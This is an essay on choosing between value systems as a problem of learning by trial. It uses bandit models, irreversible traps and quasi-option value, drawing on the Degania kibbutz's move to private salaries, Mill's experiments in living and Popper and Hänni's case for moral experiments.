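# Exploring moral options when experiments on values cannot be undone

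## Choosing between value systems as a problem of learning by trying

A value system is a set of standards by which a person, a society or an AI ranks actions and outcomes, together with the practices that express those standards. People who are unsure which value system is right can debate the question, but they can also try one for a while and see how it goes. Computer scientists, economists and psychologists have a well-developed theory of learning by trying, which they use for choices such as which drug to prescribe or which machine to run. The theory is about how to balance exploration (choosing an option in order to learn about it) with exploitation (choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge). It is awkward to apply to values because some trials of a value system are permanent and some change the preferences by which people judge the result.

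Degania, Israel's oldest kibbutz, made a choice of this kind. A kibbutz is a collective settlement whose members own its wealth in common. For most of the century after its founding in 1910, Degania's members paid their salaries into a communal account and drew an allowance according to need. In 2006 they began a one-year trial of private salaries, and in February 2007 they voted by 85% to make the change permanent, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Israel’s oldest kibbutz votes for privatisation* (2007). Members would now earn according to ability, pay for services such as electricity and water, and pay a progressive tax to support the least well off. Allan Shapiro, a retired lecturer who had moved there in 1955, opposed the change when the trial began but voted for it at the end. Nirit Hadar, who had lived there for 27 years, thought the decision had ruined the traditional kibbutz, according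 to Ynetnews' *Oldest kibbutz succumbs to privatization*.

Degania could formally return to sharing income, but it would have to amend its articles. Israeli regulations require at least 75% of the votes at a general meeting for any such amendment, as Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior and Free Market Norms*. Just over a quarter of the voters could therefore block a return. Among the kibbutzim that still share income, the trend is towards the new model. Getz and Goldemberg (2026), in *קיבוצים שיתופים ושיזוריים*, a University of Haifa survey, counted 33 kibbutzim that were still wholly or partly collective at the end of 2025, down from 39 five years earlier. Four of the 33 had already decided to switch, and eight more were debating it.

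### The bandit problem

The simplest model of learning by trying is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015), in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*, give the example of a worker who earns money for each working widget and has two machines but can run only one at a time. The worker picks a machine at random and gets ten good widgets, then a faulty one. The worker can stay with that machine, exploiting what they already know, or give up some certain income to find out what the other machine can do.

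Few real choices are purely exploration or purely exploitation. Psychologists can separate the two in the laboratory with an "observe-or-bet" task, in which a participant either watches which of two lights comes on and earns nothing, or bets on a light and gets no feedback about the result. Outside the laboratory, people usually gain information along with a reward, as when a diner who enjoys a meal also learns something about the restaurant, so Mehlhorn and colleagues treat exploration and exploitation as points on a continuum.

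Researchers measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is the total payoff it loses over a run of choices compared with a stated standard. The standard is usually the best possible policy, which somebody who already knew all the payoffs would follow. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains how regret can define precisely what it means to learn an environment. Total regret must grow more slowly than the number of periods, so that the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for bandits, partly because a bandit has no states, so a bad choice lowers the current payoff without changing later options.

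### A worked example

Suppose a community lives under an arrangement that yields a value of 0.6 per period, and it can try another that nobody has lived under. The new arrangement yields 0.9 per period with probability 1/3 and 0.3 with probability 2/3, so its expected value is 0.5 per period. Trying it for one period reveals which value is correct, and the community has ten periods in all.

A community that never tries the new arrangement gets 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. A community that tries it once can expect more, even though the new arrangement's expected value is only 0.5 a period, because it can then keep whichever arrangement is better. With probability 1/3 that is the new one at 0.9, and with probability 2/3 it is the old one at 0.6, which averages 0.7 a period. The expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.8. The trial lowers expected value by 0.1 in the first period and raises it by 0.1 in each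 of the nine that follow.

That gain depends entirely on being able to go back. If the community can never leave the new arrangement once it has tried it, it collects 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, which is less than it would have collected by staying where it was. The table gives the total for each case and the average regret, measured against a community that knew the payoffs from the start and so collected 7.0 on average.

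| Policy | If the new arrangement is good | If it is bad | Average total | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Try once, free to return | 9.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Try, never able to return | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Most real cases lie between the last two rows. In these cases, a bad result traps the community with probability *q*, putting it in a state that nobody can leave and where payoffs stay low. A trapped community receives 0.3 instead of 0.6 in each of the nine remaining periods, a loss of 2.7. A bad result has a probability of 2/3, so the possibility of a trap lowers the expected value of the trial by 2/3 × 2.7 × *q* = 1.8*q*. Trying is then worth 6.8 − 1.8*q*, which exceeds 6.0 only when *q* is below 4/9.

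A longer future favours the trial only up to a point, because it gives the community more time to use what it learns but also more time stuck with a bad result that cannot be undone. For a horizon of *n* periods, the trial is worth running when *q* is below (*n* − 2) / (2(*n* − 1)). This limit is 4/9 for ten periods and just under 1/2 for a hundred, and it stays below 1/2 however long the horizon. With these payoffs, a community that thinks a bad result is more likely than not to be permanent should not run the trial, even if it expects to last for ever.

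The timing of the trial also matters. A community that waits until the tenth period to experiment collects 9 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 5.9, because it has no time left to use what it learns. Visitors to a city follow the same logic when they stop looking for new restaurants near the end of their stay.

Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, gives a medical example with the same structure. A new drug extends life by either two years or ten, with equal probability, while the established drugs give five years on average. If a doctor prescribes the new drug without testing it, patients gain an average of six years. If a trial first establishes how good the drug is, the doctor can return to the established drugs when the new one turns out to be weak, and the average rises to 7.5. The extra year and a half comes entirely from the cases in which the doctor switches back. Askell adds an option missing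 from the bandit problem, which is to "evade" the choice between exploring and exploiting by putting resources elsewhere or delaying the decision.

### From slot machines to value systems

The machines in the bandit model correspond here to whole value systems, such as equal sharing with communal ownership, or pay by ability with a safety tax. A community rarely tries one element of a value system alone. Degania, for example, changed its pay, its charges for services and its taxes together. The payoff is how well things go under a value system, by whatever standard is correct. The horizon is the period in which anybody can act on the lessons from the trial.

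When the options are value systems, the 1/3 in the worked example partly measures moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or valuable rather than about facts. A machine's chance of producing a faulty widget, by contrast, is a fact about the machine. Klenk and Van de Poel (2021), in *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments*, illustrate the difference with the lockdowns of 2020. Governments did not know how many lives a lockdown would save or how to weigh those lives against lost freedom and livelihoods, and better epidemiology would have helped only with the first question.

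Moral probabilities also tend to rest on little experience, which by Askell's reasoning makes a trial more valuable. She compares an untested coin with one that has landed heads in about half of a million flips. The right estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both, but five heads in a row should shift the estimate a lot for the untested coin and hardly at all for the other. A community's confidence in an arrangement that nobody has lived under is like confidence in the untested coin.

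The learner is the part of the model that fits a society worst. The theory assumes a single agent who bears the loss from a trial now and enjoys the benefit later, whereas a society consists of many people with different stakes and different amounts of time ahead of them. In the worked example with no trap, a member who expects to stay for one period loses 0.1 by agreeing to the trial, one who expects to stay for two breaks even, and only those who expect to stay longer gain. A community of short-stay members could therefore keep voting down a trial that would benefit the community as a whole. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove a related result for a bandit that many self-interested agents face one after another, each making a short run of decisions. Each agent has some reason to explore within its own run, but the group still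 explores too little, and its regret grows in proportion to time. The paper shows that this failure is typical and does not depend on a contrived worst case.

### Experiments on means and experiments on values

The trial at Degania was two experiments, one on means and one on values. An experiment on means takes the goal as settled and tests what serves it. The members tested whether private salaries make people work harder, and they got an answer when factory output jumped, as McGirk reports in the Time magazine article *The End of a Zionist Idyll*. An experiment on values tests the goal itself. Here the members were testing whether a member's income ought to depend on ability, which production figures cannot settle.

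*Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) uses a domestic example to distinguish learning about values from learning about facts. A friend, Alice, asks how she looks in an unflattering dress. You would normally lie, but this time you tell the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes, exactly as you predicted. If you still come away thinking that you should tell the truth more often, you have learned something, and it cannot be a fact about Alice's reaction, because you had already predicted that correctly. The example suggests a rough test for larger cases. If the community knew every factual consequence of an arrangement in advance, any remaining doubt about adopting it would be about values.

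Most trials test both means and values, as Popper and Hänni grant. This matters because a bad result in an experiment on means is a low payoff, while in an experiment on values it may be a wrong done to somebody. People can learn much by trying an action about whether it is wrong only if they start out thinking there is a fair chance that it is. The 0.1 that the community gives up in the first period of the worked example may therefore stand for an injustice to some of its members, and those who bear it need not be the ones who benefit later.

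### Three assumptions that may fail

The calculation that favours the trial makes three assumptions that are reasonable for widgets but doubtful for values: that a payoff signal exists, that the community can repair its mistakes, and that its standard of judgement stays fixed.

In the worked example, one period of trial reveals a number, 0.9 or 0.3. Degania's year of trial revealed private bank accounts, harder work, an emptier dining hall and, in Hadar's view, less festive festivals. Members who agreed on every item in that list could still disagree about whether it amounted to 0.9 or 0.3, because their dispute was about how much each item mattered. One response is to design better trials. Klenk and Van de Poel define a moral experiment as a collective and structured process that gives two or more otherwise similar groups different direct experiences of a moral problem, with an institution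 to gather, discuss and interpret what they report. They imagine a country that tries different pandemic measures in different regions. Degania had no comparison group. Even a well-designed experiment of this kind yields people's considered judgements, which somebody must still turn into a payoff.

Popper and Hänni set out a rule for choosing under moral uncertainty that multiplies the value each moral theory assigns to an act by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds up the results. They note that the rule has a weakness, because a theory's preferences settle its numbers only up to multiplication by a positive constant. Suppose a community gives probability 1/3 to an individualist theory, on which the new arrangement is better by 0.3, and 2/3 to an egalitarian theory, on which it is worse by 0.3. The weighted sum is −0.1, so the community should keep what it has. Tripling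 all the individualist numbers leaves every ranking within that theory unchanged, but the sum becomes +0.1 and the advice reverses. To use the rule, a community must first decide how to convert one theory's units into the other's, and a trial does not provide the conversion rate.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory also assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything and make up any losses later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Kosoy gives a minimal example of a trap, in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A learner who cannot tell the actions apart in advance has no safe way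 to find out which is which. Many standard algorithms explore at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

Social traps can form more slowly. Seven of the 33 kibbutzim that Getz and Goldemberg counted have adopted a mixed form, in which veteran members keep the collective terms and every new member joins on the new ones. Since nobody can join the collective side any longer, it can only shrink, and the old arrangement can end without a vote. Getz and Goldemberg describe the mixed form as a long transition towards the new model. Whether this outcome is a trap also depends on its payoffs, which must be low. Degania's manager told McGirk that the change was an evolution, while Hadar said that Degania was no longer a kibbutz. People who disagree about the values in question will also disagree about which permanent states are traps, and therefore about the size of *q*.

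The last assumption is that the people who judge a trial at the end use the same standard as the people who began it. Shapiro's change of mind fits at least three accounts. He may have learned over the year that private salaries were better by the standard he had always held. The year may have changed that standard. Or he may have kept his view but given up hope that it would prevail; he told the reporter that he was nostalgic for a dream of community he had held before he came. The 85% vote does not distinguish between these accounts, and only the first is learning in the sense the bandit model requires.

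Evidence from other kibbutzim suggests that the reform changed members' attitudes. Abramitzky and colleagues used about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011 to compare kibbutzim that introduced market wages early with those that did so late. After the reform, members gave more support to differential wages and less to joint ownership of the means of production. Some of this could be ordinary learning about means, and Abramitzky and colleagues attribute the shift to better living standards and a stronger work ethic. In support of that reading, agreement with the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" did not change, and support for a safety net for weaker members rose. But attitudes began to shift two years before the reform, around when deliberation usually starts, so some of the change came before anybody had lived under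 the new system.

A trial can also change who judges it. Moran Chen, who returned to Degania after several years away, told the newspaper J. Weekly that she would almost certainly not have come back under the old model. Any later vote on the reform includes people like her, whom the reform brought in.

### Five views

Writers draw five conclusions about how a community should proceed. Popper and Hänni argue for testing values early and often, and for forgiving some of the wrongs that result, because moral knowledge improves every later choice. In the terms of the worked example, they expect the later gains to outweigh the loss from the trial in many cases. Others would delay irreversible steps to keep what economists call quasi-option value, the gain from being able to act on information that arrives later. A third view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill's 1859 call for "experiments in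 living", is that many ways of life should run side by side, so that everyone can learn from a failure that traps only a few. Kosoy, and Plaut and colleagues, supply the mathematics for a fourth view, that a learner should explore only with a guide. The learner asks a mentor what to do when an action might be a trap, and so lowers *q* before taking the risk. The fifth view is that the framework itself is mistaken, because living under a value system changes the person who judges it, so 0.9 and 0.3 were never fixed quantities that a trial could reveal.

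## The view that societies should test values early and often

The argument for testing values by living them goes back to Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill first defended free speech on the ground that people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so they need to hear opposing opinions. In the third chapter he applied the same reasoning to conduct. He argued that as long as people are imperfect, it is useful for them to make "different experiments of living", because people find out what a way of life is worth by practising it.

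Mill argued that people with no wish to live unusually might still learn from those who did. He expected few experiments to improve on established practice, but thought human life would become "a stagnant pool" without those few. He therefore wanted society to give unusual ways of living the freest possible scope, so that it could see in time which of them deserved to become customs. He accepted existing customs as evidence of what earlier people had learned, but gave reasons for discounting them. Earlier people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it, and a custom that suited them may not suit somebody with a different character. He also urged people to defend this freedom early, because those who see only one way of life soon lose the ability to imagine another.

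Part of this argument fits the bandit model badly. A slot machine pays every player at the same rate, but Mill thought the value of a way of life depends on who is living it. He compared a life to a coat or a pair of boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. If he is right, one person's successful experiment is only weak evidence that the same life would suit someone else. Variety would still be worth having, because different people need different lives and choosing for oneself exercises faculties that imitating others does not.

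Mill set a limit on such experiments with what is now called the harm principle, which allows society to coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Experimenters must act at their "own risk and peril". A newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a speaker who says the same to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house. The principle clearly protects a kibbutz that all its adult members chose to join. It gives less support to a change like Degania's, where a majority adopted private salaries and the minority had to live under them or leave.

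Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, asks what people may do when they think someone else's experiment has gone wrong. In his example, John openly takes up a practice that concerns only himself but that most of his small town considers immoral. Some neighbours want to bang pots outside his house or ostracise him until he stops. Others plan to reason with him individually, or to avoid him and advise their friends to do the same. Mill forbids the two organised campaigns as punishments, but permits private argument and avoidance. Yet if enough neighbours avoid John separately, he ends up as isolated as if they had agreed on a boycott. Swan concludes that the test must be whether each neighbour respects John's individuality, by not deceiving or manipulating him and by leaving the decision to him, even if the combined effect on him is severe.

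That test may settle who deserves blame, but experimenters still face severe social consequences. The test also allows pressure that distorts the evidence. In one of Swan's variations, John hears a fair argument and finds it unconvincing, but gives up the practice in public anyway because he cannot bear confrontation. Townspeople who saw him stop would wrongly conclude that his experiment had failed.

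### Moral experiments and local wrongs

Popper and Hänni want societies to accept more risk than Mill did. They regard his experiments in living as largely factual, because a person finds out whether a profession suits them or how much they enjoy a certain kind of relationship. A moral experiment tests whether an act is wrong, and its main evidence is the experimenter's own moral intuition after acting. Mill thought society could easily bear the inconvenience of experiments that mainly concern the experimenter, and he let it prohibit those that violate a duty to somebody else. The central cases of moral experiment, by contrast, carry a real chance of wronging somebody else.

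The risk is of committing what Popper and Hänni call a "local" wrong, an act that would be wrong if the information it produced had no value. They return to the friend who tries being honest about Alice's dress. If the friend will die right after giving the advice and nobody else will learn from it, there are no later choices to improve, so the friend should not try honesty if it is a small wrong here. If many such choices lie ahead, the honest answer may be right overall, although it is still a local wrong to Alice.

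Their case therefore depends on showing that moral information can be worth this sacrifice. They argue separately that living through a choice yields moral evidence that people are unlikely to get from thought alone, and then ask how much that evidence is worth.

### The value of moral information

The formula that Popper and Hänni use gives an act *a* the value

v(*a*) = Σ P(theory *i*) × (value of *a* by theory *i*, given that theory *i* is true).

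They call this the expected objective value of the act. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, analyses essentially the same formula under the name Expected Conditional Choiceworthiness. The important words are "given that theory *i* is true", which are missing from the simpler rule in the previous section. That rule just weights each theory's valuation by its probability.

Popper and Hänni show the difference with what they call the Butchery Case. A person gives equal probability to two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts animals to some extent and one that counts only humans. By the animal-inclusive theory, a lifetime as a vegan is worth 1,000,000 and a lifetime as an omnivore is worth 0. By the humans-only theory, the vegan life is again worth 1,000,000, but the omnivorous life is worth 2,000,000. The person has two options:

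- **Random:** toss a fair coin and follow the resulting diet for life.
- **Class:** pay $100, worth 100 units by either theory, to attend a class in which they butcher and cook a chicken. The experience will reveal which theory is true, and they will then live accordingly.

| Option and method | Humans-only theory | Animal-inclusive theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by either method | 1,500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
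| Class, naive method | 1,499,900 | 499,900 | 999,900 |
| Class, given that each theory is true | 1,999,900 | 999,900 | 1,499,900 |

The naive method puts Random ahead of the class by 100 because it treats the class as a 50% chance of each diet, like the coin, but with a fee. This is wrong because it uses the humans-only theory to value the vegan life even when the person has learned from the class that the theory is false. If the humans-only theory is true, the person will learn this and eat meat, which is worth 2,000,000 minus the fee. If the animal-inclusive theory is true, the person will become a vegan, which is worth 1,000,000 minus the fee. The average is 1,499,900, so the class is much better than Random.

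The table corrects several errors in the draft. Popper and Hänni write 149,900 instead of 1,499,900, and they give the naive averages as 750,000 and 749,900. They also appear to have swapped the labels of the two theories, so that the theory on which animals matter favours eating them. The corrected figures support their conclusion.

Russell gives an example in which someone who uses naive averaging would turn down moral information even when it is free. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or give it up for a coin toss that gives her either 96 or nothing. She does not know whether it is rational to be averse to risk, and an oracle offers to tell her. Naive averaging gives 36 for gambling, 32 for keeping the sticker and only 31 for asking the oracle first. The conditional formula raises the value of asking to 40, which makes it the best option.

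In the Butchery Case, the advice also holds however one theory's units are converted into another's. The class beats the coin by 499,900 whichever theory is true, so tripling one theory's numbers does not change the advice. Popper and Hänni, following Russell, point out that the class wins under any rule that prefers an option known to be better whichever theory is true.

However, the example leaves out the chicken. It counts only the fee, so it gives no weight to the local wrong at the centre of the argument. If killing the chicken is a wrong of size *w* by the animal-inclusive theory, the class is still better by both theories as long as *w* is below 499,900. Between that figure and 999,800, the class has the higher average but is the worse option if animals count, so the advice again depends on how the two theories' units convert. Above 999,800, the coin has the higher average. Killing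 one chicken is a small wrong compared with a lifetime of meals, but any wrong done by trying a new value system on a whole population might not be small compared with the value of what the trial teaches.

Russell also proves that a person who always welcomes moral information must sometimes refuse factual information, if they think risk aversion might be rational. His example is Rico, who is unsure whether to follow standard expected utility or a risk-averse rule that squares the probability of each improvement. Rico can take 23 for certain or accept a gamble. If the standard theory is true, the gamble also gives him 23. If the risk-averse rule is true, the outcome depends on two coin flips. He gets 32 if the first coin lands tails. If it lands heads, he gets either 96 or 0, depending on the second coin.

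Before either toss, the gamble is worth 22 by the risk-averse rule, so Rico should take the certain 23. If he first sees how one coin lands, the gamble is worth 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he will accept it either way. Looking at the coin would therefore lead him to accept a gamble that he now has reason to decline, so he should prefer not to look. Similarly, a society that is unsure how cautious to be cannot assume that even a free test is always worth running.

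### The advantage of testing early

Popper and Hänni add timing by spreading the choice over a life of 10,000 days. A coin flip decides each day's diet, but on day *T* the person can pay *x* for the class and then live by the true theory on every remaining day. A vegan day is worth 100 under either theory, while an omnivorous day is worth 0 under the animal-inclusive theory and 200 under the humans-only theory.

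According to the draft, the person should pay only if *x* is below 100(10,000 − *T*), which is 900,000 on day 1,000 and 100,000 on day 9,000. This limit is twice what the draft's own payoffs justify. The coin already picks the right diet on half of the days, so the class adds an average of 50 a day, and the limit should be 50(10,000 − *T*), or 450,000 on day 1,000 and 50,000 on day 9,000. This matches the Butchery Case, where the class gains 500,000 before the fee, or 50 a day for 10,000 days.

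With either multiplier, the largest justifiable local wrong shrinks steadily as time runs out. A local wrong equivalent to 200,000 would be justified on day 1,000 but not on day 9,000. This is why Popper and Hänni want moral experiments to come early in a person's life and early in the development of a new field.

### Learning about the old arrangement

A community that tries something new may also find out what its old arrangement was worth. He (2025), in *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks*, gives the example of somebody who has doubts about a committed relationship, dates other people and ends up surer of the original partner. The paper divides the option value of exploring into two parts. If *s* is the uncertain worth of the status quo, *n* is the uncertain worth of the alternative, and E stands for an average over the possibilities, then

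- switching value = E[max(*s*, *n*)] − E[max(*s*, average *n*)]
- catalytic value = E[max(*s*, average *n*)] − average *s*.

Switching value comes from the chance that the alternative turns out better than expected. Catalytic value comes from learning how good the status quo is, and it can be positive even when the alternative looks worse beforehand and its value is already known.

The community in the previous section's worked example knew that its old arrangement was worth 0.6 per period. Suppose instead that the old arrangement is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.4, and the new one is certain to be worth 0.5. After comparing them, the community keeps the old arrangement if it is worth 0.8 and switches if it is worth 0.4. It then gets 0.65 on average, so the catalytic value is 0.05 per period. If the new arrangement is worth 0.9 with probability 1/3 and 0.3 with probability 2/3, as before,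 the average rises to 0.7 and the switching value is also 0.05. Half of the benefit then comes from learning about the old arrangement. A trial may therefore have been worthwhile even if everybody returns to the old way of life.

The model assumes that exploring the alternative reveals exactly what the status quo is worth, and that people can learn this without living under the alternative. This is optimistic for value systems. A kibbutz member who visits a town sees what private salaries buy, but may not discover how much they would miss the common dining hall. The paper also describes people exploring options they expect to reject, but in the model the chance that they switch approaches one half as uncertainty about the status quo grows.

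### Why people run too few moral experiments

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude others from it. Popper and Hänni argue that moral experiments usually fit this description, as does much other research. Onlookers may learn less than the experimenter, but they can see what happened, hear how it felt and design less demanding experiments of their own. Because the experimenter bears the burden while others share the benefit, people acting in their own interest will run too few experiments. Banihashem and colleagues proved something similar for self-interested agents who take turns choosing in a bandit problem.

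Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) note in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* that governments still make too little use of randomised trials, and that moral objections to experimenting on people are one proposed explanation. If that explanation is right, rewarding experimenters would not be enough, because the public would also have to accept being part of a trial.

Popper and Hänni's main proposal is to lower the penalties for moral experiments that go wrong. Courts would treat moral pioneers more leniently in new fields such as gene editing and AI, and legislatures would wait longer to regulate them. Ethics committees would count the moral information a study might produce as a point in its favour. Punishments for young offenders would increase more gradually with age instead of jumping at the age of majority. Societies could also sponsor clubs where people practise leading a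 community, and ideological movements that might run more dramatic experiments. In private life, people would forgive their friends' moral mistakes, welcome changes of mind and share what they had learned. Popper and Hänni do not propose direct grants to moral experimenters or patents on moral intuitions.

A legal defence of this kind would be hard to administer, as Popper and Hänni admit. A court would have to estimate how much an offence taught everybody else, and an experiment by an admired or powerful person might make a wrong seem normal. Leniency would also have to depend on novelty, since repeating a familiar type of fraud teaches nobody anything. Mill had a simpler remedy that excused nobody. He wanted the state to act as a "central depository" that collects and circulates the results of many people's trials, so that each experimenter can benefit from the others.

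The effects on other people can also be harmful. He argues that people who use others as benchmarks harm them without compensating them, and recommends taxing exploration and subsidizing successful matches. Moral experiments can inform onlookers while injuring participants, and calling the experiments a public good leaves out the injuries.

### Who bears the wrong

The most direct objection is that it is wrong to harm one person in order to treat others better later. Popper and Hänni answer that the usual distinction between doing harm and allowing it does not help the objector. People who refuse to experiment will do harm later out of ignorance, so they are allowing themselves to do harm, which may well be worse than doing a smaller harm now. An objector could reply that morality concerns what a person does at present, so Popper and Hänni suggest experimenting passively. For example, someone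 might take a leadership role in a local club, knowing that they will make some mistakes in unfamiliar decisions, but never choose an act because it might be wrong. Popper and Hänni also reject the ideal of never doing harm, which they think would rule out much of a good life.

These replies compare the harm an experimenter does now with the harm the same experimenter would do later, without addressing the fact that the people harmed now may not be the people spared later. Better advice for Bridget does not make Alice any less hurt. Mill's limit avoided this problem by making experimenters bear their own risks. Popper and Hänni say that society should take on some of the experimenter's burden, but a lighter sentence does not help the victim, who may value seeing the wrong punished. If society wants the information, it could compensate the people harmed and, when possible, ask for their consent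 first. Neither step would justify every experiment, but both would shift more of the burden to those who benefit.

Passive experiments have the same difficulty. Club members bear the consequences of a new leader's mistakes, and they may not know that they are helping someone learn. Such an experiment is easiest to defend when the members understand their role and can leave.

### Whether the lessons are worth the cost

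Popper and Hänni also consider whether each experiment may teach too little. Being honest about Alice's dress may teach someone how to treat Alice but not Bridget, let alone when lying is acceptable in general. They reply that people should choose experiments with "surgical precision" to test particular claims. Adults also already know a lot about morality, and may need only a few cases to adjust how they weigh one value against another. A single experience can also draw a person's attention to a consideration they had ignored, such as mercy. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out this benefit, because nobody can assign a probability to a consideration they have not thought of.

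The Butchery Case makes the cost objection look weaker than it is, because the class in it always reveals the truth. If the class pointed to the right theory only 60% of the time, following its advice would still be better than flipping a coin by 99,900 after the fee. But the largest wrong to the chicken that the class could justify, measured by the animal-inclusive theory, would fall from 999,800 to 199,800. Weak evidence can justify a small fee, but much less wrongdoing than certainty would. Most social trials give weak evidence about values, so the case for running them is strongest when the possible wrong is minor or the participants accept it.

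### When the experiment is irreversible

Popper and Hänni make one explicit exception, saying in a footnote that moral information is not worth an increased risk of existential catastrophe. They still recommend experimenting intensely with AI before the stakes rise as high as they might "in a few years". They wrote this in December 2023, so by their reasoning the time for lower-stakes experiments was short.

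Their formula has no separate term for irreversible steps that fall short of catastrophe. The Butchery Case makes this omission hard to see because the coin also fixes a diet for life, so the person has no reversible option to lose, while the class leaves them free to live by whatever they learn. If the class instead had a probability *q* of trapping the person in a permanent state worth 0 by either theory, its value would fall to 1,500,000(1 − *q*) − 100, which beats the coin only if *q* is below about 1/3. If the trap is worth −8,500,000, *q* has to be below about 0.05. As the trap gets worse, the acceptable probability approaches zero.

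The exception for existential risk is therefore the extreme case of a restriction that the formula already implies. The same calculation applies to any experiment that might permanently worsen a society's institutions, so nobody can recommend such an experiment without an estimate of *q*. As in Kosoy's example of a trap, experimenters cannot safely get that estimate by running the experiment, but other people may be able to learn from what happens to the experimenters.

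Catalytic value also disappears when nobody can return. The community in the earlier example might learn that its old arrangement was worth 0.8, but only after giving it up for good. Mill described a related loss when he discussed people who sell themselves into slavery. Staying in a situation is evidence that a person finds it at least bearable only if they stay voluntarily, which a slave does not. Mill concluded that freedom does not include the freedom to give it up, and he thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, although ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some binding commitments. Similarly, if nobody can leave a value system, the fact that it lasts is not evidence of its worth.

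A possible trap also changes the argument for acting early. In the 10,000-day version, the default is worth 100 a day on average, life after a successful class is worth 150, and a trapped life is worth 0. If the chance of a trap is *q*, a class on day *T* is worth up to (50 − 150*q*)(10,000 − *T*). When *q* is 0.2, this is positive and still largest at the start. When *q* is 0.4, it is negative, and an early class loses the most.

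The probability *q* may fall with time, for instance if other people's experience shows how to avoid the trap. Suppose it falls from 0.2 at the start to 0.05 by day 1,000. Attending at once gains 200,000 on average, while attending on day 1,000 gains 382,500, even though the person spends the first 1,000 days following the coin. The extra 182,500 is an example of quasi-option value, which is a reason to wait before taking an irreversible step.

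## The view that irreversible steps should wait

Economists first analysed this reason for waiting in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a planner who can preserve a wilderness or develop it but cannot restore it afterwards. The planner does not know how much people will value the wilderness in future, but expects to find out. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning adds to the value of preserving the land for now, and called this addition quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year for projects that a planner must carry out in full or not at all. The same argument gives a community a reason to delay a permanent change of values, if losing an established way of life is like losing a wilderness.

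### A two-period example

Suppose a community can permanently replace its present arrangement with a new one. The new arrangement is worth 4 in the first period. In the second period, which stands for the rest of the future, it is worth +20 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, with equal probability. The present arrangement is worth 0 in both periods. By the start of the second period, everyone will know whether the new arrangement is good, whatever the community does in the meantime.

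If the community adopts the new arrangement at once, it can expect 4 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 4. This is more than 0, so a community that had to decide now or never should adopt it. If the community waits, it gives up the first 4 but adopts only after good news, which is worth ½ × 20 = 10. If it could adopt at once and freely drop the arrangement after bad news, it could expect 4 + 10 = 14.

| Policy | If the new arrangement is good | If it is bad | Average |
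|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt now, permanently | 24 | −16 | 4 |
| Wait, then adopt only if good | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Adopt now, free to return | 24 | 4 | 14 |

The size of the good outcome does not affect whether the community should wait, unless delay would reduce it. A community that waits still collects the +20 if the arrangement turns out well, so that figure cancels out of the comparison. Adopting the arrangement permanently now is better only if the first-period gain exceeds the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss it brings, which here is ½ × 20 = 10. The community should therefore wait even if the good outcome is worth 2,000.

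Most changes can be undone, but with some loss. If abandoning a bad arrangement means a loss of *c*, with *c* no more than 20, adopting at once is worth 14 − ½*c*. This is better than waiting if *c* is below 8. At Degania, the loss would include the effort of winning the necessary three-quarters vote.

### What quasi-option value measures

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines quasi-option value by comparing two planners who both decide to wait. One expects to learn how good the change is before choosing again. The other replaces the uncertain payoff with its average and plans on that basis. If *X* is the second-period payoff from the change and E stands for an average over the possibilities, then

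quasi-option value = E[max(0, *X*)] − max(0, E[*X*]).

In the example, waiting is worth 10 to the planner who expects to learn. The other planner sees an average payoff of 0 from adopting later, so waiting is worth 0 to that planner. The quasi-option value is the difference, 10, and it can never be negative because planners can ignore any news they receive. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain payoffs with their averages.

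Arrow and Fisher treated the correction as a tax on development. A planner who works with averages compares 4 for adopting with 0 for waiting, and adopts. A tax of 10 reduces the value of adopting to −6, so the planner waits, which is the right decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the tax does not always rule out adopting. If the new arrangement brought 12 in the first period, the quasi-option value would still be 10, but adopting at once would be worth 12 and waiting only 10. They were answering the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value can be negative. They thought he had confused it with the overall advantage of preservation, which can be negative.

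Writers on investment use a different figure. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that option value in that literature is how much more a decision-maker gains by being able to postpone than by making the best now-or-never choice. In the example this is 10 − 4 = 6. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis calls this net figure quasi-option value. The extra 182,500 from delaying the class in the 10,000-day example is also a net figure.

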